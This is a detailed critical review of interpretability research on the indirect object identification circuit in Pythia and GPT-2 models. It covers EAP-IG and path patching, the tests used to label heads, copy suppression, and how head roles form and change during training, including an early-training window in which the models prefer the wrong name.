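Tigges et al. used two procedures. The first, EAP-IG, is automated and finds a small set of connections that is enough to reproduce most of the model's performance, but it doesn't show what those connections do. The second is path patching, followed by tests of what each head does. The claim that Pythia uses GPT-2's algorithm is based on path patching.

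Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) developed EAP-IG in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* because patching connections one at a time is slow. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, or connections from the output of one head or MLP to the input of another. An older method, edge attribution patching, estimates the separate effects of patching each edge all at once. For each edge, it multiplies the change in the sender's output between the original and the changed prompt by the gradient at the receiver, which is how fast the model's score changes with small changes in the receiver's input.

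This estimate fails where the gradient is flat. Suppose a name mover already puts nearly all of its attention on "Mary". A slight change to its query has no effect, so the gradient is near zero and the edge gets a low score, even if replacing the whole query would move the attention to "John". Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several blends of the two prompts:

score(*u* → *v*) = (*z*′ᵤ − *z*ᵤ) · (1/*m*) Σₖ ∇ᵥ*L*(*x*′ + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x*′)), for *k* = 1 to *m*

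Here *z*ᵤ and *z*′ᵤ are the outputs of sender *u* on the original and the changed prompt, *x* and *x*′ are the two prompts as sequences of token vectors, *L* is the logit difference with its sign reversed, and ∇ᵥ is the gradient at the input of receiver *v*. With *m* = 5, the value they recommend, the blends contain 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the original prompt.

Tigges et al. applied EAP-IG to 70 IOI prompts and changed versions with swapped names. They picked edges by absolute score, so that both helpful and harmful edges could enter the circuit. They then used a binary search, between one edge and 5% of all edges, to look for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. This search is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit only if adding edges never makes a circuit worse. In GPT-2 small, adding heads did make the circuit worse, as the 26-head circuit was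 further from the full model than the 13-head one.

The 80% threshold may also be less strict than it sounds. Hanna and colleagues use a scale on which the model's score on the changed prompts is 0 and its score on the original prompts is 1. Swapping the repeated name reverses the right answer. If the same name counts as correct throughout, a model with a logit difference of 3 on the original prompts would have one of about −3 on the changed prompts. A circuit at 80% on this scale would have a logit difference of about 1.8, which is 60% of the model's. If the threshold is instead 80% of the model's logit difference, the circuit needs 2.4. Tigges et al. say only that the circuit keeps 80% of the whole model's performance, which could mean either.

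IOI was also one of the tasks on which EAP-IG did worst in its original tests. Measured by logit difference, its circuits for GPT-2 small levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits found with real activation patching quickly passed 0.8. Hanna and colleagues changed the prompt differently, replacing S2 with a third name, so their numbers don't apply directly here. Still, they are a reason to rely more on the path patching.

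Tigges et al. worked backwards from the logits in the same three rounds that Merullo et al. used on GPT-2 medium. They then used fixed tests to decide what each head was doing, so they could repeat the analysis on one model after another.

### How a head gets its label

| Label | What the test measures | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | Copy score: how often a name is among the head's top five output tokens when the head attends only to that name | Above 10% |
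| Copy suppression | CSPA score: how much of the head's effect on ordinary text is copy suppression | Above 10% |
| S-inhibition | What happens to the name movers when patching removes the head's signal to them | Logit difference falls; name movers attend less to IO and more to the repeated name |
| Duplicate token | In a random sequence that occurs twice, attention from each token to its own earlier copy | Above average |
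| Induction | In the same sequence, attention from each token to the one after its earlier copy | Above average |

The copy score comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, which multiplies the residual stream at a name, just after the first MLP, by the matrix that determines what the head writes, then applies the final normalisation and the unembedding. The result is what the head would add to the logits if it attended only to that name.

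A threshold of 10% is low for this score. GPT-2 small's three name movers all scored above 95%, but its average head scored under 20%, so an ordinary head might pass. Tigges et al. acknowledge that such thresholds can be arbitrary. They report that theirs selected a small set of heads responsible for most of the direct effect on the logits, which suggests that few irrelevant heads passed.

The copy score also doesn't measure where a head attends, so it can't distinguish name movers from other heads that copy. For example, Tigges et al. classify head 4.6 of Pythia-160M as a name mover for part of training because of its copy score. But the head is in layer 4, and the fully trained model's S-inhibition heads are in layers 6 and 7, too late to affect where it attends. In the fully trained model, head 4.6 counts as an induction head, a type that also copies tokens.

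"Above average" is a weak requirement too, because most heads score close to zero on induction. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of 144 heads score 0.9 and the rest score 0.01. The average is then 0.04, so a head that gives 5% of its attention to the right token passes. Tigges et al. also checked the heads' attention patterns by eye. They chose the simpler test for this stage because the heads involved can be spread widely through the model.

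The S-inhibition test is the best of these because it intervenes on the model and checks for a specific effect on other heads. However, a head could also pass it by promoting the right name rather than inhibiting the wrong one. If a head's signal made the name movers attend to the IO name, "Mary", and carried no information about "John", removing that signal would reduce their attention to "Mary". Each head's attention adds up to 100%, so the attention taken from "Mary" would have to go elsewhere, often to "John", and this could produce all the changes that the test requires.

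Tigges et al. describe their test as the original one for comparing the token signal and the position signal, but none of its three conditions tells the two apart. It is therefore unknown whether the position signal matters more than the token signal in Pythia, as it does in GPT-2 small. Pythia could well differ, because it encodes positions in another way. Changing the two signals separately would give a clearer answer, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats them as separate variables.

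### Three ratios

To judge whether a model uses the known algorithm, Tigges et al. calculated one ratio for each round of path patching:

ratio = Σ |effect of each head with a known role| ÷ Σ |effect of each head|

| Ratio | Receiver | Heads that count as known |
|---|---|---|
| Output ratio | Logits | Name movers, negative name movers, copy suppression heads |
| Name mover ratio | Name movers | S-inhibition heads |
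| S-inhibition ratio | S-inhibition heads | Induction heads, duplicate token heads |

Each ratio runs from 0 to 100%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two name movers add 1.2 and 0.8 to the logit difference, a copy suppression head adds 0.6, a negative name mover subtracts 0.4, and the absolute effects of all the other heads sum to 1.0. The output ratio is then (1.2 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4) ÷ (1.2 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 1.0), which is 3.0 ÷ 4.0, or 75%.

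Using swapped names can roughly double a head's measured effect compared with using three unrelated names. A ratio of effects avoids this problem if every effect doubles, because the ratio stays the same.

The output ratio uses absolute values, though, so a model in which copy suppression heads help can get the same score as one in which they do harm. If the copy suppression head in the example subtracted 0.6 instead of adding it, the logit difference would be 1.2 lower, but the output ratio would still be 75%.

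The unexplained 1.0 is ambiguous as well. It could be the sum of a thousand effects of 0.001, which would be little more than noise, or it could come from one unknown head that matters more than the second name mover. Such noise lowers the ratio most in large models, because small random effects can't cancel out when their absolute values are summed, and Pythia-2.8B has seven times as many heads as Pythia-160M. A high ratio is therefore somewhat more impressive in a large model than in a small one.

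### The circuit in Pythia-160M and the larger models

Tigges et al. found that the ratios were generally above 50%, and that the output ratio was above 70%, in the larger models as well as in Pythia-160M. Name movers, copy suppression heads and S-inhibition heads were active in every model they analysed.

Haklay and colleagues list the Pythia-160M circuit head by head, crediting the analysis to Tigges et al. It has 14 heads:

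| Role | Heads in Pythia-160M | Number in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.6 | 2 |
| Duplicate token | None | 3 |
| Induction | 4.6, 4.11, 5.0 | 4 |
| S-inhibition | 6.6, 7.2, 7.9 | 4 |
| Name mover | 8.2, 8.10, 9.4, 10.7 | 3 |
| Negative name mover | 9.1 | 2 |
| Copy suppression, lowering the right name | 9.5 | The same 2 |
| Copy suppression, lowering the repeated name | 8.9 | None |
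| Backup name mover | None listed | 8 |

Head 10.7 is a name mover here but a negative name mover in GPT-2 small. The shared number is a coincidence.

Pythia-160M differs most clearly from the other models in having no duplicate token heads in its circuit. It detects the repeated name through induction heads alone, whereas GPT-2 small and the larger Pythia models use both types. The S-inhibition ratio can't distinguish the two types because it adds them together. Since the larger Pythia models also use duplicate token heads, the difference between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small can't be a general difference between the two families.

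The missing backup heads probably mean very little, since none of the three rounds knocked out the name movers.

The evidence is weakest for head 2.6, the previous token head. None of the ratios covers a head this early in the circuit and, as in GPT-2 medium, path patching with swapped names could not have found it. The label presumably comes from Tigges et al.'s general test of how much each head attends to the token just before. When Haklay et al. ran the model on 150 passages from the Pile, head 2.6 attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. Another head may therefore provide input to the induction heads, instead of 2.6 or alongside it.

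The labels hold up moderately well at the group level. In the weight-swapping test by Haklay and colleagues, the Pythia-160M groups scored 0.10, compared with −0.24 for random groups. That score is about halfway between those of the GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 small groups.

### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) explained head 10.7, one of GPT-2 small's two negative name movers, by studying what it does on ordinary text. In the paper's example, the earlier layers predict "love" after "All's fair in love and", although "love" is already in the text. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

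The head's weights fit this account. For each token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues calculated how the head would change the logits if it attended only to that token. For 85% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. They also calculated which token in the vocabulary the head would attend to most if the model were predicting a given token. For 96% of tokens, it was the predicted token itself.

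To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything else. They kept only the part of the head's output that lowers the token it attends to, and only for the 5% of tokens in the text that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. They replaced the rest with its average. This is copy suppression-preserving ablation, or CSPA, and it gives the score that Tigges et al. used:

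CSPA score = 1 − *D*(CSPA) ÷ *D*(removal)

*D* measures how far the model's predictions move from the originals, first when only the head's copy suppression is left and then when its whole direct effect is removed. If the predictions moved by 0.023 in the first case and 0.100 in the second (invented numbers), the score would be 77%. Head 10.7's actual score is 76.9%.

This score has a weakness as a test for other heads. McDougall and colleagues found that many late heads in GPT-2 small that are not negative heads also kept more than 50% of their effect under this kind of ablation, although head 10.7 had the highest score. So a threshold of 10% can't do much to identify copy suppression.

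Head 10.7 hurts performance on the IOI task by suppressing the correct answer, "Mary". By layer 10, name movers 9.6 and 9.9 have already raised the logit of "Mary", which also appears in the prompt. As with "love", head 10.7 attends back to the word and lowers its logit, though too little to change the answer. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, the two negative heads had no prediction of "Mary" left to suppress, so they stopped lowering its logit. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in that experiment to these two heads.

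Tigges et al. report that copy suppression heads in Pythia contribute to the right answer. Their explanation is that both names are already strongly predicted when these heads act, and the heads lower the more frequent one. A simple mechanism could be equal attention to each occurrence of a name. "John" occurs at two positions and "Mary" at one, so a head would give two thirds of its attention to "John" and lower the "John" logit about twice as much as the "Mary" logit. The head would then follow the same rule as head 10.7 in GPT-2 small but have the opposite effect on the answer, because its input is different.

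The head list for Pythia-160M includes two copy suppression heads with opposite effects. Head 8.9 helps by suppressing the repeated name, while 9.5 hurts by suppressing the correct name, as does the negative name mover 9.1. McDougall and colleagues had also found heads that suppress the correct name in Pythia models as large as about 6B parameters. So copy suppression does not simply hurt in GPT-2 and help in Pythia.

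The heads' positions suggest a reason. Head 8.9 is in the same layer as the first two name movers, 8.2 and 8.10, so no name mover can affect its input. Heads 9.1 and 9.5 are one layer later, when 8.2 and 8.10 may already have put "Mary" ahead. If so, a copy suppression head helps if it acts before the name movers and hurts if it acts after them. Patching the path from 8.2 and 8.10 to the queries of 9.5 would test this. This can't be a general rule, however, because GPT-2 medium's head 19.1 lowers the repeated name even though it comes after most of the name movers.

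It is also unclear why models form such heads. McDougall and colleagues consider three explanations: the heads may keep the model from being overconfident, they may correct early heads that copy too readily, or they may cancel a side effect of using the same matrix to encode tokens and to compute logits. The last explanation can't account for the heads in Pythia, because the Pythia models, unlike GPT-2 small, use separate matrices for these two purposes.

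### Larger models have larger circuits

Tigges et al. also found that the circuits EAP-IG identified had more heads and MLPs in larger models, with a correlation of 0.72 between circuit size and model size. For IOI, Pythia-70M had the smallest circuit and Pythia-2.8B the largest. They conclude that more heads share each role as models grow, and that heads do not necessarily become more specialised.

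This explanation is plausible and agrees with Merullo and colleagues' idea that larger models have more alternative paths, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. There are only six Pythia sizes from 70M to 2.8B, and with one point per model, a correlation of 0.72 could easily arise by chance. Tigges et al. also averaged the circuit sizes over checkpoints, including early ones where the model can't yet do the task. They note that the circuits mean little at those checkpoints for that reason. Pythia-70M, the smallest of the six, never learns the task.

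The growth of the circuits is also unsurprising, since Pythia-2.8B has about 21 times as many heads as Pythia-70M. A circuit with five times as many heads in the larger model would still be a much smaller share of that model's heads. The count alone doesn't show that the additional heads have the same roles as the others, because EAP-IG does not identify what each head does.

### Whether the algorithm is the same

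One objection to the three ratios is that Tigges et al. looked for roles that others had identified in GPT-2 small, so they were bound to find known types of head. They answer that the ratios account for this, because if components with some other role were important to the task, their effects would count in the denominator but not in the numerator, and the ratio would fall.

This is a good answer to one version of the objection. If Pythia solved the task mainly with heads that didn't copy names, the output ratio would be low, but it is above 70%. However, the answer depends on the tests excluding heads that don't have the role being tested. A head with an unknown role and a copy score of 15% counts as a name mover, so its effect raises the ratio instead of lowering it.

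Some components can't lower the ratios. The denominator includes only attention heads, so the MLPs could behave quite differently in Pythia without changing the ratios. Heads that patching with swapped names can't detect, such as those that act before S2, also add nothing to the numerator or the denominator.

The circuit description also doesn't explain what guides the copy suppression heads. The second round used only the name movers as receivers, and Tigges et al. say that the copy suppression heads do not use the output of the S-inhibition heads. GPT-2 medium has a similar gap, since the heads that guide head 19.1 are mostly unexplained.

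Tigges et al. gave their answer as part of an argument about training, in which they applied the same thresholds at every checkpoint and saw that the ratios stayed level. A lenient threshold does little to weaken that argument, because it is equally lenient each time. It matters more for the claim that Pythia and GPT-2 small share an algorithm, which depends on how high the ratios are. It is hard to say whether 70% is high without knowing the ratios for GPT-2 small itself and for a task that the model solves in some other way.

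Even a ratio of 100% would not show how individual heads are connected within a stage. The name mover ratio adds up the effects of all the S-inhibition heads on all the name movers, so it would be the same for a model in which every S-inhibition head directs every name mover, one in which each directs a different name mover, and one in which a single S-inhibition head produces nearly all of the effect.

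The evidence is nevertheless stronger than a list of matching heads would be. Path patching showed that changing the S-inhibition heads' output changes what the name movers do, and that changing the output of the induction and duplicate token heads affects the S-inhibition heads. These connections between classes of heads exist in models whose architecture and training text differ from GPT-2's, so they don't depend on GPT-2's architecture or training text. Nobody seems to have tested whether individual heads are connected in similar ways, although Pythia-160M has only three S-inhibition heads and four name movers, which leaves twelve paths to test.

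## When the head roles appear in training and whether they last

In 2024, Tigges et al. repeated their Pythia measurements across a training run of 300 billion tokens. They concluded that the head roles appear after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes, and that the algorithm then stays the same even as individual heads gain and lose these roles. Work from 2025 and 2026 broadly supports the first conclusion for the simpler heads and confirms that heads gain and lose roles. The evidence that the algorithm stays the same is weaker, mainly because that evidence starts late in training.

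### Measuring a role over time

Tigges et al. used EAP-IG to find a circuit at each checkpoint. They scored every head in that circuit with the role tests, added up the scores for each role, and normalised the total across checkpoints. For name movers, the total is

*S*(*t*) = Σ *s*ₕ(*t*), over all heads *h* in the circuit at checkpoint *t*

where *s*ₕ(*t*) is the head's copy score. The plotted value is presumably *S*(*t*) divided by its highest value in the run, though they don't give the exact formula.

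Normalising the totals makes it easier to compare timing across models of different sizes, but it hides how strong the role is. If one model's total copy score peaks at 0.9 at the end of training and another's peaks at 9, both normalised curves finish at 1. The total also hides turnover, because heads scoring 0.9 and 0.1 give the same total as two heads scoring 0.5 each. It also depends on which heads the search finds. If EAP-IG includes 20 more heads with copy scores of 0.05 each, the total rises by 1 although no head has changed.

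In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Tigges et al. instead plotted only the first head to take on each role in each model. This tends to give earlier dates, especially in large models, which have more heads to choose from. The two versions give the same timings, so the dates don't seem to depend much on how the scores are combined.

### When the roles appear

In most of the models, induction heads appear soon after 2 billion tokens. Name movers appear between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Copy suppression heads appear in the same period, but the models differ in how fast these heads develop and how strong they become.

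These dates all fall within the first 3% of training, but they are coarse. The upper end of the name mover range is four times the lower end, and only three checkpoints (steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000) lie between them. The date for induction heads is close to step 1,000, the first checkpoint after step 512, so these heads could have started forming earlier.

Tigges et al. do not report when S-inhibition heads or duplicate token heads form during training. The omission of S-inhibition heads is more serious, because name movers that formed before them would have nothing to direct their attention away from the repeated name. This may be relevant to the below-chance window described in *Copying Before Suppression* (2026).

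Tigges et al. are "reasonably sure" that the new heads cause the rise in performance, because these heads contribute most to the task and appear at or just before the rise. The timing is weak evidence, since many other things change in the same period. For example, *Start Making Sense(s)* tested how well Pythia models separate the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Their performance shifted markedly at steps 1,000 and 2,000, or 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. Showing that name movers cause the rise in IOI performance would require intervening on them at the checkpoints where it happens.

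### Larger models do not always learn sooner

The models with 410M to 2.8B parameters learn IOI fastest. Pythia-6.9B and 12B learn it more slowly, with curves like that of Pythia-160M. Once a model starts to learn the task, its logit difference generally doesn't fall, apart from small fluctuations.

Tigges et al. suggest that the heads can form only so quickly, even in larger models, and that this limits how quickly performance can improve. This may be right for the models they analysed, but they did not search for circuits in 6.9B or 12B, so it is unknown whether the name movers in these two models formed late, or formed on time and had little effect at first. The slower curves could also be due to chance variation in two training runs.

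### Onset across model sizes

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) compared when previous token heads emerge in models of different sizes. The study used nine training runs each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M, and measured how much attention each head gave to the preceding token in ordinary stories. In every size, the highest score rose sharply around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. In larger models, the rise started earlier, was steeper and reached a higher peak.

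Larger models reach onset only slightly earlier. Trott's estimate is −0.18 per unit of log model size. If both onset and size are on a base-10 log scale, a model ten times as large reaches onset in about a third fewer steps. This is less than the gap between neighbouring checkpoints, which are a factor of two apart at this stage.

Part of the difference may also come from the measure. Trott defined onset as the step at which the score starts rising faster than a threshold, averaged over many thresholds. If two curves start to rise together, the steeper one passes these thresholds sooner. He also took the maximum over all heads, and Pythia-410M has eight times as many heads as Pythia-70M. Still, the consistency across sizes is impressive, though it concerns only where heads attend, since Trott did not test what they contribute to predictions.

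The heads' positions were much less consistent than their timing. Yongzhong Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found one exceptionally strong previous token head in each model it examined, 3.2 in Pythia-160M and 5.2 in Pythia-410M. The published IOI circuit for Pythia-160M lists 2.6 instead, but the evidence for that head is weak. Head 3.2 comes before the circuit's induction heads in layers 4 and 5, so it is an obvious candidate for the head that feeds them. Patching the path from 3.2 to their keys would test this.

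### The shared-data explanation and a rival

Tigges et al. suggest that the Pythia models' shared training data could explain why the timings agree. They cite the quantization model of neural scaling, a theory that models learn skills in order of how often the training data requires them. If the theory is right, models of any size trained on the same text should learn the same skills in the same order.

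They did not test this explanation, which could mean two things. The timing might depend on the overall mixture of text, in which case shuffling the data would change it little, or on a particular stretch of text, in which case shuffling would shift it. Results from a single data order can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found another possible cause. They trained small GPT-2-style models with different batch sizes (the number of sequences per training step) and context sizes (the number of tokens per sequence). To date the onset of induction heads, they fitted three straight segments to the curve of the best head's score and took the first bend. They then fitted a formula to 35 models, including six Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B:

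*U* = *e*^13.26 ÷ (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

*U* is the number of steps before onset, *B* the batch size and *C* the context size. Model size had no detectable effect. With Pythia's batch size of 1,024 and context size of 2,048, the formula gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. This is earlier in training than the point reported by Tigges et al., but it marks the start of the rise, before the heads are strong.

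Every Pythia model has the same batch size and context size, so the formula predicts that induction heads appear at the same point in training in all of them, without using the data order. The GPT-2-style models also learned from a different collection of text, which makes it less likely that a particular stretch of Pythia's data explains the timing. But Pythia contributes only one combination of batch size and context size to the fit. The formula also covers only induction heads, and no one has tested whether name movers follow a similar rule.

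The formula fits well, though not as well as the correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts suggests. Both counts have batch size times context size as a factor, and this varies greatly between the models, so the counts would correlate strongly even if the formula predicted steps poorly. On models left out of the fit, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the log of the number of steps.

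### Tokens, steps and loss

"At the same time" can mean after the same number of tokens, after the same number of steps, or at the same loss (the model's average prediction error). Tokens and steps are interchangeable within Pythia, but not between families. According to the formula from Aoyama and colleagues, halving Pythia's batch size would delay the onset of induction heads from about 390 to 500 steps, but bring it forward from about 0.8 to 0.5 billion tokens.

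A third way to order checkpoints is by loss. Larger models usually have a lower loss after the same number of tokens, so heads that appear at the same token count in two models of different sizes probably appear at different losses. If a model had to reach a certain loss before name movers could form, larger models would usually form them after fewer tokens. Tigges et al. plot their results only against tokens, so they don't test this directly.

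Aoyama and colleagues compared the onset of induction heads with the loss at the end of training. As they raised the batch size from 4 to 64, onset came earlier in steps and the final loss improved. Beyond 64, the final loss got worse again. Early onset is therefore not a reliable sign of a better model. This comparison doesn't show what loss a model has reached when its induction heads form.

### Heads that lose their roles

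The heads that perform a role can change after the role has formed. Tigges et al. followed the top heads for each role in Pythia-160M. Head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion, while the model's performance on the task stayed steady. They saw a similar change in successor heads, which continue sequences such as "Thursday", "Friday". Head 5.9 lost this role late in training, just as head 11.0 was getting better at it.

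Head 4.6 is a weaker example of other heads compensating for a change than it seems, because a high copy score doesn't show that it attended to the right name in IOI prompts. If 4.6 never contributed much to the answer, the other heads had little to make up for when it changed. Its direct effect on the logits before 30 billion tokens would show how much it contributed, but Tigges et al. don't report it.

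Head 4.6 stayed in the circuit, since it ends up as an induction head. The induction test measures only attention and the copy score measures only output, so 4.6 may have attended in much the same way throughout and changed only its output.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, has better evidence of turnover because he knocked out the heads that changed. He used sequences of random tokens to track induction heads in three open models, Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. A head counted as an induction head if its attention to the correct token was at least 50 times a uniform baseline.

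In Pythia-1B, Xu dates the first such heads to about 6 billion tokens, partly because his main series has no checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion. In a separate calibration, one head was at 125 times the baseline at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. This earlier date agrees well with the one from Tigges et al.

Three of Pythia-1B's early induction heads later lost the induction pattern. Disabling them at the first checkpoint with induction heads lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points. At the end of training, disabling them had no more effect than disabling random heads from the same layers. They had become attention sinks, heads that put most of their attention on the first token and contribute little to the task.

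In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads later became duplicate token heads. Head 6.1's score on the induction test fell from 156 to 1 times the baseline, but disabling the head at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. A head can therefore fail the test for its old role and still matter to the task. The same could happen in IOI, but the S-inhibition ratio would not show it because the ratio counts induction and duplicate token heads together.

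Xu describes induction as a stable ability carried by changing heads. His results show that the heads change, but they don't clearly show that the ability is stable. Disabling heads lowered accuracy on his artificial test by 10.2 points at one stage of training, so accuracy must have been at least 10.2% then. By the end of training, it had fallen to about 4% to 5%.

### Overlap between circuits

Tigges et al. measured turnover across whole circuits with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of components (attention heads and MLPs) that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If one circuit contains A, B, C and D and a later one contains B, C, D and E, they share three of five components, so the similarity is 0.6.

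When each circuit was compared with those at earlier checkpoints and the results were smoothed, larger models had higher similarity and fewer sudden changes. Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M were the most volatile, which isn't surprising for Pythia-70M because it never learns IOI. Similarity to the final circuit rose over training but kept fluctuating from one checkpoint to the next.

The fluctuations were smaller when the comparison weighted connections by importance. Much of the apparent turnover may therefore come from weak components that move in and out of the circuit as their scores cross the cutoff.

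Similarity can be low even when no heads were replaced. If a circuit grows from head A to heads A, B and C, the similarity is only 0.33. In Xu's results, the first and last sets of induction heads have a similarity of 0.33 in both Pythia-1B and OLMo 1B, but Pythia-1B lost some of its early heads, while OLMo only gained new ones.

The comparison between model sizes also needs a baseline for chance, which Tigges et al. do not report. Two random selections of half a model's components have a similarity of about 0.33, compared with 0.05 for two random selections of a tenth. MLPs could raise the scores further if the search includes most of them at every checkpoint. The finding that larger models have steadier circuits is plausible, but the size of the difference is hard to interpret.

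Anyone repeating the analysis will also have to choose a smoothing method, because Tigges et al. describe a weighted average over all earlier checkpoints but print a formula that averages only the current value and the one before it.

### Whether the algorithm stays the same

The main evidence for a stable algorithm is that the output, name mover and S-inhibition ratios stay roughly level over training. Tigges et al. identified the heads again at each checkpoint. The ratios are better evidence than the normalised role scores, which don't measure whether the heads affect the answer.

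However, they calculated the ratios only after every role had appeared in the circuit. The plots in the workshop version start at about 30 billion tokens, long after name movers first appear, so they cover the last nine tenths of training but not the period in which the circuit forms. Even head 4.6 stops being a name mover at the very start of this range, which leaves little earlier data to compare with what follows.

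Tigges et al. tested every checkpoint in this range for Pythia-160M, but only about a third of the available checkpoints for the larger models. Testing a third is enough to detect a lasting change, but a brief change between two tested checkpoints would go unnoticed.

The output ratio can also stay constant while the model changes how it reaches its answer. Suppose that name movers account for 50% of the direct effect on the logits and copy suppression heads for 20%. If these shares later become 30% and 40%, the output ratio is still 70%, but the model now relies more on lowering the wrong name's logit than on raising the right one's. Plotting the two shares separately would show any such shift.

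It is also unclear which heads the ratios include. According to the main text, a head counts only if disabling it lowers the logit difference. This rule would exclude Pythia-160M's harmful heads, 9.1 and 9.5, which the circuit diagram includes. In the workshop version, the axis of the plot of copy suppression in Pythia-160M goes up to only about 0.006, while the threshold for passing the test is 0.1. Either the plot uses a different scale or the heads in it don't pass.

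The ratios support the claim that, after about 30 billion training tokens, heads with the known roles continue to account for most of the measured effects in Pythia models from 160M to 2.8B. They don't show that the models used the same algorithm when they first learned the task.

### Why performance holds when heads change

Tigges et al. suggest that self-repair may keep performance steady, but leave the question to future work. Pythia-160M shows some self-repair at the end of training. Tigges et al. note in the workshop version of the paper that heads 9.1 and 9.5 become less harmful when the name movers are disabled, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 small.

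But self-repair happens within a single run of a fixed model, while head roles change over many training steps. Training can strengthen any head that reduces the loss, so a new name mover could gradually replace an old one even in a model with no self-repair.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by disabling a head at a checkpoint shortly before it loses its role. If self-repair is responsible, other heads should already compensate, and performance should barely fall. If performance does fall but later recovers without the head, further training must have compensated for its loss. Head 4.6 would be a natural first case, provided that it affected the answer at all.

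## Experiments on early checkpoints, where models prefer the wrong name

The evidence for a stable algorithm starts at about 30 billion tokens, long after the Pythia models have learned the IOI task. Tejas Dahiya and Cole Blondin studied the earlier period in *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) and found that the models get worse at the task before they get better, and for a while prefer the repeated name to the correct one. In experiments on checkpoints from this period, they traced the wrong preference to heads that copy names, and part of the recovery to a head that forms later.

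### The below-chance window

Dahiya and Blondin scored each checkpoint on a forced choice between the two names. A prompt counts as correct if the logit difference is positive, so a model with no preference scores about 50%. Their three main models start near 50%, fall well below it and then climb to nearly 100%. They call the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy the floor.

| Model | Step at the floor | Tokens seen | Accuracy | Logit difference at the floor | Final logit difference |
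|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 31.7% | −0.753 | 3.790 |
| Pythia-410M | 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 29.3% | −0.702 | 3.093 |
| Pythia-1B | 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 36.3% | −0.543 | 3.226 |

The true low points could lie between saved checkpoints, which are 1,000 steps apart. To see the dip more clearly, Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, trained another 160M model and saved it every 50 steps up to step 3,000. Its lowest point is at step 2,850, or about 6.0 billion tokens. This run lasted only 10,000 steps, 7% of the official run's length, so its "mature" checkpoint is from much earlier in training than the others.

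Pythia-160M's loss on a fixed sample of the Pile fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.96 at step 3,000, so the dip is not a general failure of the model. The model also rarely answers with the wrong name. At the lowest point of the dip, it gives the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%, and on 98.7% of prompts its most likely next token is neither name.

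The dip appears in every training run that Dahiya and Blondin tested at this size. They used nine 160M models from PolyPythia, a collection of extra Pythia training runs. Three had a different overall random seed, three a different data order and three different starting weights. Accuracy at the lowest checkpoint ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%, with a mean of 27.7%. Picking the lowest of many checkpoints exaggerates a dip somewhat, but for the official 160M model they picked it using one set of names, and accuracy on a second set was lowest at the same checkpoint.

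The models trained with a different data order also have the dip, so a particular stretch of Pile text can't be the cause. The results don't include the training step at which each dip reaches its lowest point, so they don't show whether reordering the data changes the timing.

Changing the prompts doesn't remove the dip either. With new names and new sentence templates, Pythia-160M's accuracy at the bottom of the dip was 34.2%. On 34 hand-written sentences with more varied wording, accuracy was 2.9% for Pythia-160M and 14.7% for both Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. When names were two tokens long and scored as whole names, Pythia-160M was right 7.5% of the time. The standard templates may understate the problem, although 34 sentences is a small sample.

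### The claim of steady improvement

In 2024, Tigges et al. reported that once models begin learning a task, their performance is "generally non-decreasing". The dip doesn't strictly contradict this if learning is taken to begin at the lowest point. But performance falls before it rises, and the period just before the rise is informative. Tigges et al. used the same models and the same logit difference, but a dip to −0.75 is easy to miss on a plot that goes up to nearly 4.

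The timing is a bigger problem for their explanation of the rise, which they attribute partly to the name movers that appear between 2 and 8 billion tokens. All four low points in performance fall between 2.1 and 6.0 billion tokens, so name movers also seem to be forming at about the time when performance is worst.

Without S-inhibition heads, early name movers would tend to copy the repeated name because it occurs more often. The interventions on early checkpoints test whether this copying makes the models prefer the wrong name.

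### Disrupting the second mention

Dahiya and Blondin first looked for the position in the prompt that carries the harmful information. They ran a second prompt with a third name at S2, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to", and copied its residual stream at S2 into the original run. For Pythia-160M, they copied it in layers 3 to 5.

At the floor, the replacement raised the logit difference by 0.953, from −0.753 to +0.200. At the end of training, the replacement lowered the difference by 4.123, from 3.790 to −0.333. Random vectors of the same length changed it by almost the same amounts, +0.920 and −4.126. The effect therefore comes from destroying the information at S2, not from bringing in Alice.

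This reversal adds little information beyond the sign of the model's original logit difference. Without the information at S2, each name effectively occurs once, and the prompts balance which one comes first. Nothing is left to distinguish the right name from the wrong one, so the average logit difference should be near zero whatever the model has learned. Removing the repetition will therefore raise the logit difference in any model where it is negative and lower it in any model where it is positive.

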